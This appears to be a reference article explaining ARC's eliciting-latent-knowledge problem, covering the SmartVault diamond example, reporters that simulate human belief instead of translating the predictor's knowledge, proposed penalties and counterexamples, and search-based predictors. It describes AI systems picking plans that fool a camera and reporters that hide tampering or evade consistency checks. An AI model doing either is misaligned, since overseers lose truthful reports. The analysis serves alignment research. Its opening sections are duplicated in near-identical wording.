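# Getting honest reports of what a learned system knows when it reasons by search

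## What it means for a learned system to know something it does not say

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning system to report facts that it relies on but leaves out of its output. Suppose a system forecasts what a security camera will show if a vault's defences carry out a long, complicated series of actions. It forecasts a picture of a diamond on a pedestal because it predicts that the actions will end with a convincing fake in the diamond's place. The forecast is accurate, but a person who looks at it will wrongly conclude that the diamond is safe. Nobody has asked the system about a fake, and the picture alone cannot show that the diamond has been replaced.

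The case comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that the forecaster must in some sense know about the fake, since otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the truth. The forecaster is the predictor, the trained system whose knowledge is in question. In other cases a predictor's output may be a chess move or a piece of text. Its latent knowledge is whatever it uses to do its task well but does not state in that output. To get at this knowledge, developers can train a reporter, which answers questions by reading the predictor's internal computation and can be either part of the same system or a second one. Christiano and colleagues picture the reporter as a second "head",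 an extra output branch on the same network that shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on.

A system can fail to say what it knows without intending to deceive. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog essay for general readers, gives an everyday example. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a language model answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Asked directly whether that is true, the same model might well call it a superstition. (The essay's author had not tried the second question, so this is only an illustration.) If a person gave both answers, we would say that the person knew better the first time. But the model was trained to continue text in the usual way, and text about broken mirrors usually goes on to mention bad luck. In this example, a second question is enough to bring out the knowledge. The camera forecaster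 cannot take questions, and a reporter trained on people's answers might become either a direct translator, which reports the predictor's conclusions, or a human simulator, which repeats what a person would believe on the same evidence.

### When the word "know" is fair

Christiano and colleagues list seven features instead of defining knowledge formally. They say that a case with all seven is compelling evidence that a system gave one answer while knowing a better one. For example, a reporter might answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the room?" when the right answer is "no".

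Several of the features concern the question, which must be about something definite in the world and have a plain reading both in this case and in the cases from training. The two answers must differ greatly; if they are estimates of a quantity, the gap must be large compared with the uncertainty about that quantity or the vagueness of its definition. The thing in question must have observable effects that the human roughly understands. The system must understand how people use the relevant words well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, so that a misunderstanding can't explain the wrong answer. The system would also answer correctly where the human could work out the truth, if a correct answer lowered its loss.

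The remaining conditions tie the fact to the loss, which is the number that training pushes down and measures how bad the system's outputs are. The diamond's location must matter to the loss, in that different forecasts would have scored well had the diamond been elsewhere. Some feature of the system's computation must reliably track the diamond's location, and this tracking must be a cause of the system's success. A faint trace of the location that no later step uses would not be enough. Finally, the same feature must contribute to the output on the input in question, meaning that this output does better in the actual world, where the diamond is gone, than it would if the diamond had stayed.

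This last feature is hard to apply to a flawless fake, because the picture would be the same with the real stone. The argument that the predictor knows about the swap must then rest on how it reached the picture, or on some sign of the swap that it predicts correctly, such as a flicker as the camera loses the true scene. This is probably not a problem for Christiano and colleagues, who say that the features are not necessary for knowledge, that they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary system, and that a case could have all seven and still not strike people as knowledge.

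Christiano and colleagues go ahead without a definition of "know" because their way of working only requires them to recognise clear cases. One researcher proposes a way to train a reporter, and another looks for a possible predictor with which the method would produce a plainly bad answer. Every method they had considered failed on a clear case. Finding a method whose only alleged failures depended on the meaning of "know" would already be considerable progress. They do not expect a formal definition before the problem is solved, and until then they rely on human judgement to decide each case.

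In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, a member of the project conceded that precise definitions might help someone find a solution, even if they aren't needed to reject bad ones. I think this matters more when the predictor is an actual network. Researchers can make a hypothetical case clear by stipulating how the predictor works, but with a real network they have to find out by experiment whether the case is clear.

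## What it means for a learned system to know something it does not say

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning system to report facts that it relies on but leaves out of its output. Suppose a system forecasts what a security camera will show if a vault's defences carry out a long, complicated series of actions. It forecasts a picture of a diamond on a pedestal because it predicts that the actions will end with a convincing fake in the diamond's place. The forecast is accurate, but a person who looks at it will conclude that the diamond is safe. The system doesn't mention the fake because its output is only a picture and nobody has asked about a fake.

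The case comes from a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that the forecaster must in some sense know about the trick, since otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the truth. The forecaster is the predictor in this example, meaning the trained system whose knowledge is in question. A predictor's output may also be a chess move or a piece of text. Its latent knowledge is whatever it uses to do its task well but does not state in that output. To get at this knowledge, developers can train a reporter, either a part of the same system or a second system, to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal computation. Christiano and colleagues picture the reporter as a second "head", an extra output branch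 on the same network, which shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on.

A system can fail to say what it knows without intending to deceive. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an everyday example. Someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, and the model answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The same model might well call this a superstition if asked directly whether it is true. The second question had not been tried, so this is an illustration and not a finding. If a person gave both answers, we would say that the person knew better the first time. But the model was trained to continue text the way text usually continues, and text about broken mirrors usually continues with the bad luck. In this example, a second question is enough to bring the knowledge out. The camera forecaster cannot take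 questions, and a reporter that people train on their own answers might become either a direct translator, which reports the predictor's conclusions, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe on the same evidence.

### When the word "know" is fair

Christiano and colleagues list seven features instead of defining knowledge formally. They say that a case with all seven is compelling evidence that a system gave one answer while knowing a better one. One could use these features to judge, for example, whether a reporter that answers "yes" to "Is the diamond in the room?" knows that the right answer is "no".

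Several of the features concern the question, which must be about something definite in the world and have a plain meaning both in this case and in the cases from training. The two answers must differ greatly. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them must be large compared with the uncertainty about that quantity or the vagueness of its definition. The thing in question must have observable effects that the human roughly understands. The system must understand how people use the relevant words well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, so that nobody can blame the wrong answer on a misunderstanding.

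The remaining features concern the loss, the number that training reduces, which measures how bad the system's outputs are. The diamond's location must affect the loss, so that different forecasts would have scored well had the diamond been elsewhere. Some feature of the system's computation must reliably track the diamond's location, and this tracking must be a cause of the system's success. A trace of the location that no later step uses would not qualify. Finally, the same feature must operate on the input in question, meaning that the system's output scores better in the actual world, where the diamond is gone, than it would if the diamond had stayed.

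That last condition is hard to apply when the fake is flawless, because the picture would be the same with the real stone. An argument that the predictor knows about the swap then has to rest on how it reached the picture, or on some sign of the swap that it forecasts correctly, such as a flicker as the camera loses the true scene. This difficulty does not refute the list, because Christiano and colleagues say that the features are not necessary conditions for knowledge. They also say that they do not know how to test for the features in an arbitrary system, and that a case could have all seven and still not strike people as knowledge.

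Christiano and colleagues go ahead without a definition of "know" because their approach only requires them to recognise clear cases. One researcher proposes a way to train a reporter, and another looks for a possible predictor with which that training method would produce a plainly bad answer. Every training method they knew of failed on a clear case. If researchers had a method whose only alleged failures depended on what "know" means, they would already have made a lot of progress. Christiano and colleagues do not really expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem, and until then they leave the verdict to human judgement.

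In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, a member of the project conceded that precise definitions might still help someone find a solution, even if nobody needs them to reject bad ones. This matters more when the predictor is an actual network, because researchers then have to find out by experiment whether the case is clear, whereas on paper they stipulate how the predictor works and can make the case as clear as they like.

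### Narrow questions

ARC also keeps the problem manageable by limiting the questions. Narrow elicitation means getting true answers only to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, so the system does not have to teach anyone new concepts or rule on borderline cases. In the same discussion, Mark Xu said that the state of the world always settles such a question, whether or not any human could detect the answer. Ajeya Cotra added that people must be able to understand the outcome, but not necessarily how it came about. If a robber takes the diamond using technology no one has heard of, people can still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

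Christiano and colleagues consider a person who asks whether a chair is the same chair as a minute ago. The system may represent the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. This is an ontology mismatch, a case where the system's concepts do not line up with human ones, and ARC describes the mapping between the two models of the world as the core difficulty of the whole problem. The system should still answer "yes", because "it is the same chair" is the person's explanation of why the chair looks as it did before. But if someone has secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, the system would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair has been there all along and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer is still wrong if the chair is replaced piece by piece. People may then disagree over whether it is the same chair, but the explanation is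 false because the chair looks the same only because someone chose matching parts.

The other example puts tiny machines into Bob's brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Even if the machines nudged a neuron in a way that led to the 7, the system may still attribute the answer to chance, because people have no better explanation for such a choice. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would explain this answer by saying that Bob learned the fact and is recalling it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is working his neurons to produce the word, it is wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school. The hardware may be equally strange in both cases, but a narrow answer has to include the interference only where it breaks an explanation that the human already holds.

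Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation can attribute a lot to "chance", because it cannot distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. In their example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to devote himself to paperclips five years later. They hope to deal with such manipulation by other means. They also think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety, because people whom AI systems keep safe can leave the hard questions to their wiser future selves, and because something has already gone wrong if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy.

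Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's announcement, did not object to picking out some judgements on which humans are basically competent. He worried about assuming competence on every judgement of interest until something goes wrong. A property like "the same diamond" depends on how humans model the world, and an optimiser may find cases where the details of that model matter. The chair example partly supports his concern, because a human explanation is what makes the answer wrong there, and somebody has to know which explanation the human had in mind.

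### Honest and complete answers

An honest answer is one that the system does not clearly know to be worse than another it could give. This definition follows the problem statement of Christiano and colleagues, who also require that the system with its reporter run about as fast as the original and do the original task about as well. An honest answer can be false if the predictor is mistaken, and "I cannot tell" is dishonest when the predictor has determined the answer. Because the definition compares only answers to the question asked, an honest answer can leave out a lot. For example, a reporter asked what the camera will show is honest if it says "a diamond on the pedestal".

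A complete answer is an honest answer that includes everything the system knows that would change the questioner's judgement. This second definition is this reference's own working definition, not ARC's, but it draws on the report's opening, where the worrying facts are those that "would change our evaluation" of the predicted future. In the vault example, a complete answer mentions the fake, but it doesn't mention the voltage on every wire unless the questioner is deciding something about the wiring.

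Completeness is much harder to check than honesty, because it requires some assurance about everything the predictor holds, not just the point the answer addresses. ARC often does not need this assurance, because its evaluators know what to ask. If they ask whether the video shows what is really happening and the reporter truthfully answers "no", they can reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked. Completeness is needed when the questioner does not know which question would expose the problem.

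### Where a searching system keeps its conclusion

The camera forecaster represents hidden facts. Between its input and the picture it predicts, some pattern of values stands for the swap, and the picture depends on that pattern. A chess program that works by search, by contrast, receives the whole board as input and gets its answer by computing what would follow from each move.

A game tree is the branching set of positions that follow from each possible move, each reply to it, and so on. Minimax scores the tree from its far ends backwards, assuming that the program picks the highest-scoring move at its own turns and the opponent picks the lowest. Few game-playing programs can follow every line to the end of the game, so an evaluation function, which is often learned, scores the positions where the search stops. The principal variation is the line of play in which both sides choose the moves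 that the search rates best for them. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree unevenly, through many trial runs from the current position. Each run favours moves that have scored well or that the program has seldom tried, and its result updates the average score of every move along its path.

A searching system has beliefs too. It needs a model of the rules, and a learned evaluation function contains many judgements about what makes a position good. It differs from the forecaster in where the conclusion is kept. The forecaster represents the fake on the way to its output, whereas the searcher concludes that a move loses by comparing many lines, and the program may keep only a score and the best line. Most of the grounds for its choice come from positions that never occur on the board.

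ARC's tests of knowledge give a mixed result here. The rules of the game settle whether a particular capture loses, and the score that the search gives the capture may well track the truth and determine the program's choice. But if the program avoids the capture, its consequences never happen, so they are not "out there" for a camera to record in the way that a missing diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning needs special treatment. They argue that a system making deductions in formal logic behaves much like one updating its beliefs about hidden facts, and that a direct translator could learn what the statements in the system's internal language mean. They expect this to hold even if the system uses rules of thumb to choose its next deduction, though they would want to check the claim once simpler cases work. They also note that the planner in their vault example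 could use Monte Carlo tree search with learned heuristics. Each learned part would then have its own latent knowledge, but they leave this out because they do not believe it changes the basic picture. The argument is plausible for the meaning of any single step. But a complete answer also needs a way for the reporter to pick, out of millions of steps, the few that would change a person's mind, and the argument does not provide one.

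### Reading a network from inside

Many of these systems are neural networks. To learn what a network has worked out, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes an input. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one fact from those numbers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes.

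Probing and patching correspond to two parts of ARC's test. A successful probe is evidence that something in the computation tracks the fact, but it does not show whether the network uses what the probe found. Patching can test this, because if the copied activations change the output, they play a causal part in producing it.

Christiano and colleagues observe that in the easiest case, a single neuron might represent the diamond's presence, and one could simply look at it. They worry most about predictors in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the internals, so that a reporter could in effect make up the structure that people hope to find. Even in the easiest case, the neuron might instead represent "a human thinks there is a diamond", which would give the same reading as a neuron for the diamond itself wherever people judge correctly. A probe's accuracy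 on such examples therefore cannot show which of the two it is reading.

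## A predictor that infers hidden facts: the SmartVault

A reporter that tracks the diamond is easier to compare with one that tracks people's beliefs about it when the predictor is simple enough to write down in full. Christiano and colleagues set up such a predictor for the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that the owner can watch through a camera but does not know how to operate. An AI operates it by considering many sequences of actions, using the predictor to forecast the video each would produce, and carrying out the sequence whose forecast people would rate highest. Extra cameras would make the owner harder to fool, but a sophisticated enough plan might still fool the owner. Christiano and colleagues would also rather people not have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

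### Two models of one vault

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, in which each variable has arrows coming into it from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. A variable, or node, may be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values for any given values of its parents. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

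P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Sampling from such a net is easy, because one can start at the top and draw a value for each node in turn. Inferring hidden causes from an observation can be very hard, because a great many combinations of causes might explain what the camera shows.

The predictor's net has one node each for the footage so far, the planned actions and the later footage. The predictor fixes the footage so far and the actions, computes the joint distribution over everything else, and outputs the part about the later footage. If it forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in that joint distribution.

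The people who label the reporter's training data also have a net, with different nodes. They see all the footage and the actions, infer the values of the other nodes, and answer each question from the relevant nodes.

In this setting the direct translator is a set of functions from the predictor's nodes to the human's nodes. The human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which human value covers it. The human simulator instead runs the human's inference on the actions, the footage so far and the predicted footage, without using the predictor's hidden nodes.

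Christiano and colleagues expect a real network to be a messy mixture of shortcuts, deductions and different models for different situations, rather than a Bayes net. But a predictor could work like a Bayes net, at least for some parts of the world, so a training strategy meant to work for any predictor has to work for this one. They also doubt that the messiness of a real system would make an honest reporter easier to train.

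### One swap and two answers

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two reporters can be. Suppose that for a certain plan, the predictor gives a 90% chance that someone swaps the diamond for a fake, and that the video looks the same either way. A human who sees nothing odd in the actions starts out thinking a swap 1% likely. Let L be the probability of this video, which is the same with or without a swap. Then the video cannot move the human's estimate:

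P(swap | video) = 0.01L / (0.01L + 0.99L) = 0.01

If the owner asks how likely it is that the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers 10% and the human simulator answers 99%.

The training data contains no cases like this, because people can label only cases they can follow. Christiano and colleagues suggest producing the data by having a weak AI operate the vault, which may try to tamper with the camera but only in obvious ways.

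| Case | Predictor: swap | Human, after the video: swap | Direct translator: diamond there | Human simulator: diamond there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, in training | 1% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Clumsy swap in full view, in training | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Hidden swap, after training | 90% | 1% | 10% | 99% |

Both reporters have the same loss on the training cases, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a language model trained on a flawless list of answers. Giving the true answer and giving the answer the questioner believes would both fit that list, so which one the model learns might as well be random.

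The choice matters because the SmartVault would then use the reporter's answers to pick its plans. If another plan really does guard the diamond 95% of the time, and a human would also estimate 95%, both reporters would put its success at 95%. The SmartVault would choose that plan over the swap if it used the direct translator, which gives the swap 10%, but would choose the swap if it used the human simulator, which gives it 99%.

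Bad labels would make things worse by favouring the simulator over the translator. Suppose the hidden swap gets into the training set and a deceived labeller marks it "diamond there". If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the label, the translator's loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.3, and the simulator's is −ln 0.99, about 0.01. With the correct label, "diamond gone", the translator's loss would be about 0.1 and the simulator's about 4.6.

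Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside for most of their argument, because the two reporters score equally well even on perfect data. They also think there are several promising ways to deal with errors, such as penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, or rechecking the few examples that push the reporter hardest towards simulating humans. If training favoured the translator on perfect data, it would still do so with some errors in the data. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier discussion they cite, put more weight on label errors and expected them to be a problem for sufficiently powerful systems.

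### The builder and the breaker

The search for something to break the tie is a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for a predictor that defeats them. The breaker's test case specifies how the predictor makes its forecasts and how the humans answer questions. The builder then says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder can argue that the case is implausible and ask for details until the breaker either supplies them or gives an inconsistent account. Whoever loses the argument tries again, the breaker with a new case or the builder with a new strategy. The builder first proposes training on questions that people can answer, and the breaker defeats this strategy with the human simulator.

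The builder's solution must also use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, because otherwise people would have an economic reason not to use the solution.

This standard is harsh because a strategy loses if it fails on a single strange predictor, even if it would work on every system anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would carry over to hard ones, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They study the worst case because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after AI can, perhaps with little warning. They can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. A defeat in this game therefore shows that a strategy could fail, but is little evidence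 of how often it would.

### Better labels and what defeats them

An obvious remedy is to add training cases that fool an observer but still have correct labels. The direct translator would then have by far the lower loss.

Such labels can come from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator knows that someone has, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gets some labels wrong.

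But a human could have had the operator's idea. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that does the best inference it can within the human net, in effect checking all hundred weaknesses. This reporter goes wrong only when the predictor has missed the trick, and then the direct translator goes wrong too, so the two reporters are tied again. The breaker's reporter fails later, when the SmartVault finds an attack that humans have no concepts for. For example, the SmartVault might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to any person.

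The builder next proposes to improve people's understanding with AI assistants, which could help them read, form hypotheses, run experiments and extend their net. Christiano and colleagues loosely call this "doing science". How to train such assistants safely is itself an open question, and the several proposals include debate between AI systems. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants work and are honest.

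The limit on resources is a problem here because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, may find useful knowledge with much less computation than any process that leaves people understanding it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version might take far less computation to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The assistants may then run out of budget before people have caught up with the predictor. In that case, the bad reporter does its best inference in the best net that people could reach within the budget, and it misses any tampering that depends on what they have not yet understood. A builder could answer that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. Christiano and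 colleagues would accept that as a legitimate move, but they do not see how to make the case for it.

If gradient descent is good at finding models, people might adopt the model it finds. Imitative generalization is a speculative proposal for doing this. It learns to predict what a person with AI assistance would forecast after making each possible change to the human net, and searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes the person finds improbable. People could then operate the vault and label the results using a net as good as any the training budget could produce.

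### When the best model has no diamond in it

Ideally, the search adds detail, such as how transistors behave, and leaves the meanings of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the net with the best forecasts has no nodes for them, or keeps the labels but changes what the nodes mean. A person who adopts that net can forecast the video very well but not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room. When this problem, called ontology mismatch, occurs, imitative generalization fails as a source of labels.

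In the standard example of a mismatch, an AI represents a chair as changing physical fields. Christiano and colleagues find this kind of mismatch useful for examples but unlikely in practice. It may also be one of the easier cases, since scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones. An AI might also forecast events from principles of mass sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier model that does not divide into concepts a person would recognise. They point to the large language models of the time, in which researchers could make sense of some of the internal structure but a lot of it remained unclear.

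People could still make some progress even then. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to one in which aliens simulate our universe and give us the simulation's code, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering the rules in that code might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. But people who could watch it run and see themselves in the video might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they had it. That possibility isn't enough for Christiano and colleagues, who want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net. Without such a description, a search for a match can turn up the human simulator again.

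### Penalties that might break the tie

Training can also take into account how a reporter gets its answers. Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer the training questions equally well, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity may not favor the translator over the human simulator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a dictionary, but the dictionary grows faster as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues work this out for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. They imagine a predictor that tracks every cell and humans who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. The humans explain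 the changing counts by a short list of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its size rises in proportion to the number of cells. The rules by which humans expect objects to behave grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program.

A limit on computation time rests on a similar intuition, since looking up an answer should be quicker than running human inference from scratch. But the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes, and a lookup might involve a great many of them. The translator does have an advantage, because it can reuse the results of inference the predictor has already done. Whether this is enough depends on the training questions, which would need to include problems that take the simulator a great deal of computation and the translator almost none. An encrypted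 message would not work, because neither could decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that someone will find a suitable set of questions, so this counterexample is weaker than the earlier ones.

The human simulator is also suspicious because it depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has left. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator can't work out what a human will think until the predictor has computed the rip. A penalty could therefore count all the computation used to produce every value a reporter reads.

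The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can determine that the human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. A reporter saves time if it stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that the human will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may favour it, and the reporter will then say the diamond is safe even when it has been stolen and the camera hides the theft.

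The translator also depends on details of one particular predictor. It might check for the diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce nonsense with a predictor whose nodes were arranged differently. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with almost any predictor. This difference suggests penalizing a reporter according to how many predictors it gives sensible answers with. One justification is that a good dictionary between two models reveals a lot about the model being translated, so the parameters that define the translator can also help describe the predictor.

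A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising its predictor. It spot-checks the predictor it is given, simulates a human if that predictor matches the one it memorised, and outputs nonsense otherwise. Memorising is easy if the predictor has a short description, and even an enormous predictor can have one, such as a model that applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms. Such a model would also need a description of the initial state, including people and their psychology, which could not be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the penalty, but they consider the question open.

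The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the plan includes repeated access to one spot in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor models this and assigns independent probabilities of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so the diamond looks safe on about half of the videos. A human who does not know about the memory trick gives each a 1% chance, so they find each safe-looking video surprising and think tampering and defence equally likely explanations. Over many inputs, the human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time, a successful defence 25% of the time, and almost never both, although independent events at those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers show no such pattern. People could look for these correlations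 and penalise them.

To beat this check, a bad reporter has to predict where the suspicious correlations will appear and adjust its answers to hide them. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice the size of the human net might be enough to expose the human's errors, and if the predictor's net is a trillion times larger than the human's, the extra computation is negligible. I find this the least convincing of the counterexamples, and Christiano and colleagues also say it is very far from watertight. If people choose which inputs to compare at random, the bad reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an exponentially large set of cases, and at some point honesty might become the easier policy.

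For practical use, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that has learned to imitate people will tend to miss tampering that people would miss, so when reporters disagree, a report of tampering deserves more weight. This stops working if training rewards any reporter for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with the others.

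In December 2021 Paul Christiano estimated a perhaps 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors held different views. The group was also unsure whether matching the two nets made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty, partly because a predictor might build further models of its own. In a later review under ARC's announcement, a reader wrote that the problem was still open as far as they knew.

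### Interpretations that come too cheaply

Most of these strategies assume that a reporter that really reads the predictor's hidden nodes would be a good one. Logic gives a reason to doubt this. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words stand for, and the same sentences can be true under many interpretations. Training searches for an interpretation of the predictor's nodes that makes the teacher's answers true. It might find one in which "diamond" stands for something unrelated to diamonds. The reporter's answers would then all be true under that interpretation but could still be wrong about the vault.

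How serious this is depends on why the wrong interpretation fits. Take a net with ten trillion yes-or-no nodes, and suppose that each unrelated node agrees with any given label half the time, by chance. After 40 labels, about nine unrelated nodes will still match every label. After 60, the expected number is below 0.00001. Interpretations that combine many nodes are harder to eliminate. If writing one down takes b bits, there may be 2ᵇ candidates of that length, and eliminating the accidental ones takes more than b labels. b could be very large in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues most, where even the correct translation is extremely complicated. Still, enough labels and a preference for short interpretations will deal with coincidences.

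More labels will not rule out an interpretation that fits them for a systematic reason. If "the diamond is in the room" stands for whatever makes a human think the diamond is there, that interpretation will agree with every label a human gives. A reporter could also work out the teacher's answer first, then construct an interpretation that makes it true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has an interpretation that makes them all true, though fitting one to a given network is a further task. Such a reporter gets its answers entirely from its model of the teacher, so it amounts to a human simulator with an extra step. The objection therefore does not add a wholly new kind of bad reporter, but it does show that a reporter can read the predictor's internals and match the teacher's answers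 without being a translator.

Something else has to determine the right interpretation. Christiano and colleagues have no precise definition, but they suppose that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. The right translation would then go from the predictor's net to reality, and from reality to the human net. One could therefore try to match the two nets by their behaviour. A commenter on ARC's announcement proposed treating a state in the machine's model and a state in the human's model as close when they lead to the same observations whatever actions are taken.

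The reply described a case in which someone has connected the camera and the actuators to a box that simulates the human's idea of a normal vault. This setup produces the same observations as a normal vault, so the proposal treats the two as the same. The commenter answered that a model that could not tell them apart would have no hidden knowledge to elicit, and that outside events might break the box and make the forecasts wrong. The other side responded that the predictor had to reason about the tampering to foresee how the vault would reach that state. The commenter's proposal might still work if the human could see something wrong in the steps leading to that state, but nothing guarantees that.

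The approach that excited Christiano and colleagues most in 2021 was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. In direct translation, they are consistent because the predictor contains relationships that match the human ones, whereas in human simulation the reporter looks for a story that a human would find consistent. One such relationship is that a diamond in the room is probably still there a minute later. If training could use the difference between these reasons, it could penalise an interpretation made up to suit the teacher. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say exactly what counts as a reason, or how training would use one.

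### An honest and complete answer about the vault

In the worked example, the honest answer is that the diamond is probably gone, with a 10% chance that it is still there. A complete answer would also mention the fake. The owner can reject this plan without that detail, but needs it if they will use the same camera to judge other plans.

The transistor attack is a harder case because the owner lacks the concepts to follow an explanation. A narrow answer may attribute the attack to chance, as long as it does not claim that the diamond is safe. But if the predictor has identified a cause, a complete answer should at least state that there is one, because people respond differently to bad luck and to an attack.

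Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that knows about viruses and people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. The AI should say yes, because something real makes illnesses cluster like this and "miasma" is the people's word for it. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say no, even though the pattern of illness would look the same. They would not use this case against a training strategy, since miasma is too vague a concept to give clear answers. But it shows that an honest answer can be incomplete. Someone who plans to prevent the next outbreak by perfuming the room would change their mind if they knew about viruses, but the reporter would have to teach them a new concept to explain this.

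## A predictor that searches a game tree

In chess and go, unlike in the SmartVault, both players can see everything. A person wants to learn what a strong program has worked out about moves that nobody has played yet, most of which nobody will ever play.

The closest discussion on the alignment forums is DanielFilan's *Challenge* (2021), which asked readers to find out everything that the best go program knows about go. He chose this task partly because people would have to understand how the program plans, "not just pick up on various visual detectors". The discussion covers what people could learn but not how to train a reporter, and LessWrong's index of posts on eliciting latent knowledge has no title about a predictor that searches a game tree. The analysis below is therefore this reference's own, except where it names a source.

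### A tree small enough to work by hand

Suppose it is the program's turn and it has three moves, A, B and C. The opponent has three replies to each. The program looks no further than these replies, and its evaluation function scores the positions they lead to. High scores are good for the program.

| Program's move | Scores of the replies, in the order examined | What the program has established |
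|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 8 | exactly 3 |
| B | 2, then two replies skipped | at most 2 |
| C | 14, 5, 2 | exactly 2 |

The opponent would answer A with the reply that scores 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less. The program already has 3 from A, so it skips the other replies to B. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program abandons a position as soon as it can show that the position's value does not lie between them. The first two replies to C score 14 and 5, both above 3, so the program has to check the last one. That reply scores 2, so the program picks A.

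If someone asks how good B is, the reporter can honestly answer only "at most 2", because the program skipped some of the replies to B. Those replies might all score 2 or more, in which case B is worth exactly 2, or one of them might score −40. The bound is still enough for some comparisons. Since C is worth exactly 2, B is no better than C, and the reporter can name C as the second-best move, perhaps tied with B.

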